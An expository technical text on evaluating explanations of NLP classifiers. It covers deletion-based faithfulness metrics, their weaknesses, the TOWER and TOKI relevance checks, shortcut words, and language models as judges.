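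Both numbers depend on how many words the list contains, so researchers usually average over several lengths. The average for deletion is called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/|B|) Σ [ p(x) − p(x without the top q% of words) ]

The sum runs over the percentages q in B, usually 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Sufficiency has a matching average. Suppose that a classifier gives a 100-word review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and that the program deletes or keeps the highest-scoring words:

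| Top words | Probability without them | Drop | Probability with only them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The average comprehensiveness is 0.32 and the average sufficiency is 0.12.

The same list can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier outputs 0.95 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is. A list with only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because "brilliant" keeps the probability at 0.95. A low comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't prove that the listed words were unimportant. A list with both words has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, so a list must include redundant evidence to score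 well on comprehensiveness, but it can leave that evidence out and still have good sufficiency.

On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its tokens) and 0.058 for a random ordering. When they compared the lists with words that people had highlighted, attention weights agreed best and LIME did only slightly better than chance. This fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. But LIME also has an advantage in the comprehensiveness test, because it scores words by observing what happens when words are missing, which is close to what the test measures.

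### Measures that disagree

By 2020 researchers had many explanation methods and no agreed way to choose among them. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on five properties:

- agreement with words that people highlighted
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, which they measured by masking 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the words in order of score and tracking the classifier's performance
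- consistency across networks, meaning that two networks that process a text similarly should receive similar explanations for it
- consistency across texts, meaning that two texts that one network processes similarly should receive similar explanations

The researchers tested three tasks on three kinds of network, including BERT. They rescaled the five properties to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of task and network. As in the planted-word tests, the scores depended heavily on how the researchers reduced a gradient to one number per word. For BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input averaged 0.80 when they used the length of the resulting vector and 0.36 when they used the mean of its components.

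The averages are hard to interpret. For film reviews on BERT, random scores averaged 0.52, higher than a sampled version of Shapley values (0.48) and omission (0.32). One of the five properties also measures plausibility, although Atanasova and colleagues found that methods with high faithfulness did not necessarily agree with people. On faithfulness alone they favoured gradients, whereas LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on six of the seven ERASER datasets. The two groups used different networks and removed words in different ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

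Deletion measures can give conflicting rankings of explanations for a single sentence. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four explanation methods to "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". By sufficiency, LIME's explanation was the worst of the four and omission's was the best. They also measured the fraction of words they had to delete, in order of score, before the predicted class changed. By that measure, LIME's explanation was the best and omission's was the worst.

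To decide which measures to trust, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure F prefers the more faithful of two explanations u and v:

D(F) = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v )

Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they paired each real explanation with random scores for the same text and assumed the real one was very likely to be more faithful. They proved that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate of D is off by at most ε.

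Chan and colleagues built 8,000 such pairs for each of three datasets and two networks. Averaged over the datasets, the real explanation scored better on comprehensiveness in 77% of pairs on BERT and 76% on a simpler network, and on sufficiency in 74% and 75%. On a measure that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, it scored better in just 8% and 10%, because one deletion rarely changes the class and the two explanations then tie. Another measure came close to sufficiency but needed an average of 87 runs of the classifier per text, compared with five for sufficiency. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

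A measure should easily tell a real explanation from random scores, but comprehensiveness failed to prefer the real explanation in about a quarter of the pairs. A developer choosing between LIME and integrated gradients needs a measure that can compare two real explanations, and diagnosticity does not test this. Diagnosticity also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. This is not always true, since gradient times input ranked some planted tokens lower than a random ordering would have. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences, using edited models to construct the pairs.

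### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with words missing is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the probability drops, the classifier may have lost evidence, or it may be responding erratically to broken input. Comparing the drop with the drop from random deletions helps, because random deletions break the text too. But random deletions often remove words like "the" and "of", and losing those may do a different kind of damage from losing an adjective or a "not".

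Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They wrapped a BERT classifier and trained a second network to recognise whether an input was a whole text, only the words listed in the explanation, or the text without those words. The second network also learned to recognise which class the explanation supported. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output. It gives the supported class a probability of 1 when the input is only the listed words, and 0 when the input is the remaining words.

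In one example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.4 once the words listed in the explanation are deleted. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is therefore 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this text. On a film-review dataset, the wrapper raised average comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 when the explanation was the top 10% of words by attention weight. The predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. Lists of random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it.

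This experiment shows that two classifiers can agree on every real text and still get very different deletion scores, because the scores depend on each classifier's output for texts it will never receive in use. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because ordinary classifiers don't have the detector used here. Comparing scores across ordinary classifiers is still risky. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed p(x), so a classifier that is more confident on whole texts has a higher maximum score.

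### Removing part of a word

One response is to damage the text less. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft versions of both measures, which blank out part of each word's embedding instead of deleting the word. If a word has an attribution score a between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where each component of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. For soft sufficiency q = a, so important words stay mostly intact. For soft comprehensiveness q = 1 − a, so a word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its components. Every word counts in proportion to its score, and nobody has to choose a length for the list.

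The soft versions had higher diagnosticity, at 0.529 compared with 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 compared with 0.349 for sufficiency, but the original scores were below the 0.5 expected by chance. On the same two datasets, also with BERT, Chan and colleagues had found a diagnosticity of about 0.75 for comprehensiveness, while Zhao and Aletras found about 0.41. At least two differences could explain the gap. Zhao and Aletras did not include LIME or omission among their real explanations, and their formula sets negative drops to zero, which produces ties that count as failures. Diagnosticity seems to depend heavily on which explanations researchers use to estimate it. The soft versions also still use unnatural inputs, since an embedding with half its components missing is hardly more natural than a missing word.

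Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another problem with soft measures on decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. In the variant they studied, a word's score is the probability of keeping its whole embedding, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. With Llama on film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the method. Random scores kept the most words and beat six of the seven real methods on soft sufficiency (higher is better here).

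Their remedy is to raise all the scores from a method to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose that one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the square of the first and ranks the words identically, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 1.07. After the adjustment both sets become the same, and so do their results. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve.

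When Huang and Chan controlled for the amount of text, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models they tested, as one would hope. But on comprehensiveness, only one of eight methods beat random scores on sentences from film reviews with one model, by 0.315 to 0.312, and none did with the other. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their own gradient-based method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

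### Training on masked text

Another way to meet the objection is to train the classifier on masked text. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the 10% of words that the explanations ranked as most important throughout a dataset, then trained a new classifier on the masked text. They repeated this with larger shares of words. If the new classifier does worse than one trained after random masking, the explanations had identified useful words.

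Redundant evidence can make a good explanation look bad here too. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", from which the new classifier can still learn the label. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculated the explanations after every round, so that "liked" would rank highest and be masked next. They compared four methods on eight datasets, using an LSTM and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. No method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and were rarely worth the extra computation.

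Retraining tests a different classifier from the one the developer wanted to understand. The new classifier may rely on words that the old one ignored, so the result partly reflects how much information remains in the data. The pattern of masks can also leak the correct label, because the choice of words to mask depends on that label.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) raised these objections and trained the original classifier to handle masks instead. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its words at random. They then compared the network's internal values for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts to detect inputs that were still unfamiliar, though this check cannot prove that there are none.

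With RoBERTa trained on masked text, explanation methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradients across 16 datasets. Atanasova and colleagues ranked them the other way round in 2020, which may be due in part to their classifiers not having been trained to classify masked text. The approach is only useful to developers who can train the classifier on masked text from the start, and it still leaves loopholes. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, which scores explanations using a separate model trained on randomly masked text. They got optimal scores from explanations that merely encode the label, for example by highlighting a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

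### Rewriting instead of deleting

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace removed words instead of leaving gaps. As in LIME, the program chooses which words to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes replacements and leaves the other words unchanged. Each explanation uses 20 rewritten texts, whereas LIME usually uses 5,000 texts with words deleted. The language model tries to preserve the predicted label in half of the 20 texts and to change it in the other half. The scores come from a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs.

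The test covered 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 each from film-review sentences, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. Mihaila and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the words that people had highlighted above the rest, using the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
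| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, though its lead over integrated gradients on film reviews is small. On a measure that gives more weight to precision among the top words, integrated gradients did better on film reviews and slightly better on hateful posts. LIME's results for posts and ungrammatical sentences are puzzling. Mihaila and colleagues argued that broken sentences carry no signal about grammar, but explanations without any signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 means that something made it systematically rank the highlighted words low.

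Agreement with human highlights measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. LIME-LLM's design may even push explanations towards human expectations, because the language model is given a target label and will produce words associated with it. If "terrible" becomes "great", the classifier's output changes partly because of the new word, yet the linear model attributes the whole change to the absence of the old one. Fluent rewrites are a reasonable answer to the objection that deleting words leaves holes in the text, but LIME-LLM would need something like a planted-word test to show that its explanations are more faithful.

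### From a high score to a learned rule

A high deletion score supports the first of the four premises, that the listed words are the ones the classifier used, at least for this text. It does not show whether they are good reasons. An explanation that lists "Posting" could score very well, and a classifier that has learned only shortcuts can have explanations with excellent scores.

A high score also doesn't show how the words work together. Suppose a review contains both "not" and "funny", and an explanation lists the pair. The explanation has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for the earlier classifier that needs the combination, and the same scores for the one that adds ½ for each word. Only deleting one word at a time would distinguish the two classifiers.

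A method's average score can also hide differences between texts. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six explanation methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. They found significant differences between the male and female versions on ordinary and soft deletion measures, even for models trained on particularly unbiased data. They attributed the gap mainly to the explanation methods, though the measures may contribute, since removing "she" need not disturb a model as much as removing "he". For a particular prediction, a published average is a weaker check than a direct test, in which a developer deletes the listed words from that text and compares the drop in the model's confidence with the drops for several random lists of the same length.

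## Checking whether the highlighted words relate to the class

Even if an explanation lists exactly the words that the classifier used, someone still has to judge whether they are good reasons for the prediction. A classifier can make thousands of predictions a day, and nobody will read an explanation of each one. Cho and colleagues built their relevance check, TOWER, to automate this judgement. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) then developed a successor, TOKI, in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*. The "O" in both names stands for "oracle", the software-testing term for a procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable.

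### Relatedness and well-founded predictions

Two words are semantically related if their meanings are connected in any way, such as by part and whole (car and wheel), opposition (hot and cold) or association (rain and flood). Semantic similarity is narrower, because it requires the words to mean nearly the same thing. "Desk" and "table" are similar, but "desk" and "chair" are only related. A relevance check should test for relatedness, because a word like "goalkeeper" is a good reason to label an article as sport even though it does not mean the same as "sport". Relatedness also depends on context. For example, "bank" is related to economics in a sentence about small firms but not in one about a walk along a river.

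Like Cho and colleagues, Nguyen Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and its explanation is plausible. They consider an explanation plausible if the words that contributed most are semantically related to the predicted class. A prediction can meet both conditions and still change when someone replaces a word with a synonym, so "well-founded" is a more modest name for it.

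An incorrect prediction cannot be well-founded, so a developer needs the true label before running the check. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also proposed using TOKI to monitor classifiers in everyday use, where true labels are usually missing. Without them, TOKI would have to treat every prediction as correct.

### TOWER: comparing each word with the class name

TOWER works in five steps:

1. Run LIME on the prediction. Keep the top five or ten words, and discard any with a negative score.
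2. Measure how close each word is to the class name in a word embedding.
3. Compare that number with a threshold and call the word related, unrelated or, if the number is close to the threshold, undefined.
4. Repeat this with five embedding methods and combine their verdicts on each word.
5. Combine the verdicts on the words into a verdict on the prediction.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors u and v:

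sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In one widely used embedding, "Post" has a similarity of 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", so it is about equally far from both classes.

A similarity score that is high in one embedding can be low in another, so each embedding needs its own threshold. Cho and colleagues used a dictionary to generate 32,000 pairs of synonyms from the 1,000 most common English words. They made another 32,000 pairs by combining words at random. For each embedding, the program searches for the threshold that best balances two errors, missing synonyms and accepting random pairs. Because a similarity 0.01 above the threshold means much the same as one 0.01 below it, the method includes an undefined zone around the threshold. They tried a zone of 0.07 and no zone.

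These 64,000 pairs test for similarity, but the check is supposed to measure relatedness. "Rain" and "flood" are related without being synonyms, and if associated words tend to be further apart than synonyms, the threshold will exclude many good reasons. The check can also accept too many words, because many embeddings place opposites close together, as Nguyen Tung and colleagues noted for "expensive" and "cheaper". Opposites are related, but a check on film reviews has to distinguish words that support "positive" from words that support "negative".

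Cho and colleagues considered three ways to reach a verdict on the whole prediction. The first averages the verdicts on the words. If the embeddings rate one word as 0% related, 80% unrelated and 20% undefined, and another as 100% related, the prediction is 50% well-founded, 40% ill-founded and 10% undefined. The second takes the most common verdict. The third passes the prediction if even one word is related, on the grounds that people may need only one reason to trust something. An explanation with "God" and nine header words would pass under this rule. None of the rules gives more weight to words with higher LIME scores.

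The class name is often a poor word to compare the highlighted words with. "Positive" can describe a medical test, a number or an electric charge as well as an opinion, and its embedding represents all these uses with one vector. "Gripping" is strong evidence that a film review is positive, but it has little to do with the other uses of "positive". Many of TOWER's errors occurred on reviews with the classes "positive" and "negative". Cho and colleagues concluded that the more general a class name is, the harder it is to relate words to it. They suggested replacing the name with words that describe the class, such as a definition.

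### TOKI: finding keywords first

TOKI collects such a set of words from the classifier's own explanations. A word can be related to a class through another word. For example, "extension" may not seem related to "computer", but it is closely related to "file", which is related to "computer". TOKI's designers expected words like "extension" to form clusters around the more obvious ones.

The program first explains the training texts that the classifier labelled correctly. If X is the training set, f the classifier and e the explanation method, the explanations for class c are

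E_c = { e(f, x) : x ∈ X, f(x) = c }

where c is also the true class of x. The words in these explanations form a pool W_c, in which each word has the average of its scores. TOKI then groups the embeddings of the pool words by building a tree in which the closest words join first and cutting it at a chosen distance. This distance matters a great deal. Nguyen Tung and colleagues set it to 0.3, and above 0.6 the program treated every word as a keyword.

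Next, TOKI compares the average vector of each cluster Cᵢ with the class name. The clusters that are close enough supply the keywords K_c, and the remaining pool words are the non-keywords F_c:

K_c = ∪ { Cᵢ : sim(mean of Cᵢ, c) ≥ θ }

F_c = W_c without K_c

The threshold θ comes from synonyms and random pairs, as in TOWER. Because each cluster passes or fails as a whole, a word can become a keyword even if it is too far from the class name to pass on its own.

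To check a new prediction, TOKI finds the pool word closest to each word w in the explanation. If that pool word is a keyword, w counts as related:

r(w, c) = 1 if max over K_c of sim(k, w) ≥ max over F_c of sim(u, w), and 0 otherwise

Here k stands for a keyword and u for a non-keyword. The program then adds up the attribution scores sᵢ of the related words and those of the unrelated words:

related = Σ sᵢ r(wᵢ, c)

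unrelated = Σ sᵢ (1 − r(wᵢ, c))

The prediction passes if the first sum is at least as large as the second. A vote among six embedding methods determines which pool words are keywords, and a second vote determines which words in the new explanation are related.

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels a review as negative, and the explanation gives "slow" a score of 0.20, "back" 0.25 and "through" 0.15. In the pool for "negative", "slow" belongs to a cluster with "dull" and "tedious" whose average vector has a similarity of 0.45 to the class name. "Back" and "through" belong to a cluster with a similarity of 0.15. If θ is 0.35, only the first cluster supplies keywords. All three words are in the pool, so each one's closest pool word is itself.

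| Word | Score | Keyword? | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 | |
| back | 0.25 | no | | 0.25 |
| through | 0.15 | no | | 0.15 |
| Sum | | | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The prediction fails by 0.20 to 0.40. It would have passed if "back" and "through" had scored only 0.05 each. TOWER would pass the original explanation under its most lenient rule if it counted "slow" as related.

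TOKI has no undefined zone, so a new word can count as fully related even if it is far from everything in the pool, with a similarity of 0.10 to the nearest keyword and 0.09 to the nearest non-keyword. TOKI also still relies on the class name, because a cluster of words for praise supplies no keywords unless its average vector is close to "positive".

Building the pool can take a long time, but a developer needs to do it only once for each classifier. Nguyen Tung and colleagues ran the keyword stage on 2,364 training texts for a hate-speech classifier. On a laptop, this took about 98 hours with LIME but only 77 minutes with omission.

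### Dependence on the explanation and the classifier

Neither program checks whether the explanation is accurate, so their results can only be as reliable as the method that produced it. Gradient times input, for example, often failed to rank the planted tokens highest on BERT, and a relevance check run on those lists would have checked the wrong words. A prediction based on a shortcut passes if the method instead lists words that express an opinion. A method that adds irrelevant words to its lists can also make a sound classifier fail.

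Nguyen Tung and colleagues provided direct evidence, for one of their examples, that the highlighted words affected the classifier. A BERT classifier labelled an Amazon review as negative, and LIME gave high scores to "back", "the", "anything" and "through". The review also contained phrases such as "too slow" and "give up". When the researchers removed some of the irrelevant words, the classifier changed its prediction to positive. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review, it changed that prediction to negative. Measuring relatedness with TOWER or TOKI could not have shown that the words had this effect.

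A more cautious program would check faithfulness separately. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes one for tabular data, such as medical records, that withholds a prediction if its explanation is poor. In the main experiments, a good explanation had to be faithful, stable (different explanations of the same prediction agreed) and plausible. An explanation failed if it was among the worst 10% on faithfulness or on stability, however plausible it was. The program separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.99 on five datasets. This success was partly due to the program's inputs, which included the same faithfulness and stability measurements that the researchers had used to label the explanations. A program for text could easily check faithfulness separately too, by running a deletion test before checking whether the words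 are relevant.

TOKI also depends on the classifier under test for its keywords. The classifier only supplies candidates, and a word like "Posting" should not become a keyword however often the classifier relies on it, because it is far from "atheism". But a classifier that has learned little except shortcuts will supply few good candidates, so a relevant word in a new text may have no keyword nearby and match a non-keyword instead. The same explanation, with the same words and scores, can therefore pass for one classifier and fail for another.

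Nguyen Tung and colleagues also used the pools to attack classifiers, replacing words with similar ones whose average scores suggested they would weaken the prediction. In one review, replacing "entertaining" with "humorous" changed the prediction from "positive" to "negative". On Amazon reviews, 36% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 19% for an established method that chooses synonyms by meaning alone. This is good evidence that the average scores capture something about the classifier, but weaker evidence for the verdicts, because the researchers didn't compare predictions that passed the check with those that failed. If the verdicts are valid, predictions that failed should be easier to overturn.

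### Related words that are shortcuts

Even if both programs measured relatedness perfectly, they could still accept a shortcut, because a word can be related to the class and yet be an unreliable sign of it. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the presence of "never" multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86. A reader might well accept "never" as a reason because it has an obvious connection with contradiction, but a sentence containing it can also follow from the first, as "penguins never fly" follows from "no penguin can fly". Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relies on negation in the second sentence when it predicts contradiction. Names of social groups raise a similar problem in classifiers of toxic comments.

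Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took this objection much further. They argued that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. For two classes, this means

p(y | word i is present) = 0.5

for every word, including "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and doesn't decide on the basis of that word alone. By this standard, a relevance check approves of exactly the words that a classifier ought not to rely on.

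Gardner and colleagues also showed how easily such correlations arise. Imagine that people collect texts from a balanced source but discard a negative text containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. All the positive texts with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the texts with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. If 55% of the texts with a word are positive, that share is one standard error from an even split with 100 texts and ten standard errors with 10,000.

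They applied this test to SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and found significant correlations even for words such as "for" and "to". They then gave a trained classifier single words as input. Words strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than other words did.

This standard seems too strict for debugging. Gardner and colleagues accepted that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, and most developers have that aim. They can't use the standard to decide which words to worry about, because it rules out every word equally.

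Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, made the distinction that is missing here. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" and "amazing" might both be correlated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Some reviewers may also dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is therefore more likely to disappear in new data than the one for "amazing".

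Eisenstein illustrated this with a small artificial language in which the four combinations of dish and opinion have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, although the dish has no effect on any sentence's label. Word counts alone cannot show that it has no effect, so Eisenstein concluded that identifying shortcuts requires knowledge of the task. A relevance check supplies some of that knowledge and would correctly reject "pizza" as a reason for "positive". But it tests only whether words are related in meaning, not whether replacing a word would change the correct label.

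### Unrelated words that are evidence

Negation is another case where a relevance check can reject a good reason. In Eisenstein's language, replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses the opinion just as replacing the adjective does, yet neither word is related in meaning to "positive". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes many such features as necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label. They affect the label only in combination with other words, so a classifier would make mistakes if it ignored them or relied on them alone.

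Other words look irrelevant because the reader doesn't know why they predict the class. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowd workers. A simple classifier distinguished them well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.88. It consistently associated words such as "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" with fake reviews, and "bathroom", "small" and "street" with genuine ones. Hardly any of these words is related in meaning to "deceptive" or "genuine", so a check based on relatedness would reject nearly every explanation. Relatedness is a more natural standard for classes that name a subject, like "sport" or "medicine", than for "deceptive", which describes how a review came about.

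Qu and colleagues gave the predictive words to language models and asked what might lie behind them. The models suggested that fake reviews emphasise the names of hotels and cities, while genuine ones mention rooms and prices. To test these suggestions, the researchers measured how well each review fitted each of nine described patterns. They then trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles:

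| Information used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.740 | 0.696 |
| Described patterns | 0.717 | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.779 | 0.751 |

The patterns improved accuracy only when the classifier also had the words. This supports the descriptions as a group but doesn't show that the one for "Chicago" is right. Qu and colleagues also found that city names were among the strongest signs of fake reviews in the other three cities. People who invent reviews therefore do tend to name the city, but a classifier that has learned only "Chicago" will miss this habit in Houston. Checking whether "Chicago" relates to the class name could not have revealed that the word is valid evidence within the original collection or that it is a shortcut outside it.

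The Amazon example now looks less clear-cut. "Back" may be common in negative reviews because customers want their money back, and "through" because they could not get through the book. The classifier's prediction still should not have changed when the researchers inserted just these words into a positive review. The classifier may therefore have failed to properly learn a sensible connection between the words and the class.

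### Language models as judges

A language model can process the whole text, so it could recognise "money back" as a complaint. It can also interpret "positive" as a label for a review, and it doesn't need a one-word class name or a similarity threshold.

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used four models as judges. Each judge received a text, the name of the predicted class and, for each of several explanation methods, a group of words or example sentences. The groups came from a representation inside the classifier, not from LIME. The judges rated how plausibly each group explained the prediction. Agreement between them, measured with Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.90 for toxic comments, 0.48 for film reviews and 0.23 for news topics. The low agreement on news is surprising, since relevance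 should be easiest to judge when the classes are topics. All four judges were small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the methods' average ratings were close together (1.68 to 1.89), which makes it difficult to rank them consistently.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compares language models with people as judges of explanations. The models correctly rated having no explanation as worse than having one from LIME, but their ratings differed significantly from human ratings on most measures. The study concludes that the models cannot yet fully replace human judges.

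Agreement with people would not be enough for a task like detecting fake reviews, where people don't know which words are relevant either. All eight participants in a study by Qu and colleagues were confused by the highlighted words, and many made up reasons for them. Language models can have the same difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 60% when it used its own suggestions about what distinguishes fake reviews, which it had made without seeing the predictive words. Its accuracy rose to 70% with suggestions based on those words. A judge might therefore reject good evidence if it relies on its prior ideas, or accept almost anything if it looks for a reason behind every word.

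Ravuru and Srivastava gave language models a different job. One model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that it considers unnecessary for the task, each as a line of code that is true or false for any text. This is a judgement of relevance, but the program doesn't rely on it alone. It keeps only patterns whose association with a label reappears in a separate part of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the result. The program measures

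Δp = p(c | edited text) − p(c | original text)

where c is the class associated with the pattern. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than 0.03.

BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten. A classifier may therefore not use a pattern even if it correlates strongly with a label in the training data.

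The results for film reviews are the most relevant to words like "amazing". Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 word patterns that were strongly associated with a label, and BERT relied on none of them. Editing them changed the probability by less than 0.01 on average. They had expected this, because words of praise and blame are what the task is about. An edit that preserves the opinion has to replace "superb" with something equally favourable, so the small change suggests that BERT responded to the meaning and not just to that word. This test seems a better way to recognise a legitimate reason than measuring a word's distance from "positive", though the result comes from a single training run on each dataset.

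The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 sampled from the other tasks, 94 kept the correct label. An edit that removes one pattern may change something else that affects the classifier. The method also misses any shortcut that the language model doesn't propose or that a line of code can't express, such as a topic or a style of writing.

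## When an explanation leaves out the context of a word

Relevance checks compare words with the class one at a time, and most explanations also score words one at a time. But words affect each other's meaning. "Good" is praise in one review and part of a complaint ("not good") in another. When a list of highlighted words seems to take no account of this, the fault can lie in three places:

- The classifier ignores context. It responds to "good" in the same way whether or not "not" comes before it.
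- The explanation hides context. The classifier responds to the combination "not good", but the scores of the separate words don't show this.
- The relevance check ignores context. It accepts "bank" as a reason for "economics" even where the text is about a river.

A list of words can look the same whether the classifier ignores context or the explanation leaves it out, but the two faults need different repairs. Retraining a classifier is wasted effort if it already handles "not good" correctly and only the explanation fails to show it. The next section deals with classifiers that ignore context.

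### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Suppose that two classifiers give these probabilities for the class "positive":

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "good" only | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "not good" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Classifier A has learned something about negation. "Not" has little effect by itself, but it turns "good" from strong praise into a complaint. Classifier B has learned only that "not" is a bad sign and "good" a slightly favourable one, and it adds the two effects, so the "not" in "not bad" would also lower a review's score.

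Both classifiers give "not good" a probability of 0.10, and the Shapley values for that text are identical too. For A they are

φ(not) = ½ [(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.9)] = −0.45

φ(good) = ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.4)] = +0.05

For B, "not" lowers the probability by 0.45 and "good" raises it by 0.05 in either order, so the averages are again −0.45 and +0.05. The effect of "not" in A is −0.1 or −0.8, depending on whether "good" is already there, and averaging removes exactly the information that distinguishes the two classifiers. The interaction keeps it:

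I = p(not good) − p(not) − p(good) + p(neither)

This is −0.7 for A and 0 for B. (B is additive only on the probability scale. In log-odds, the interactions are −3.99 and +0.55.)

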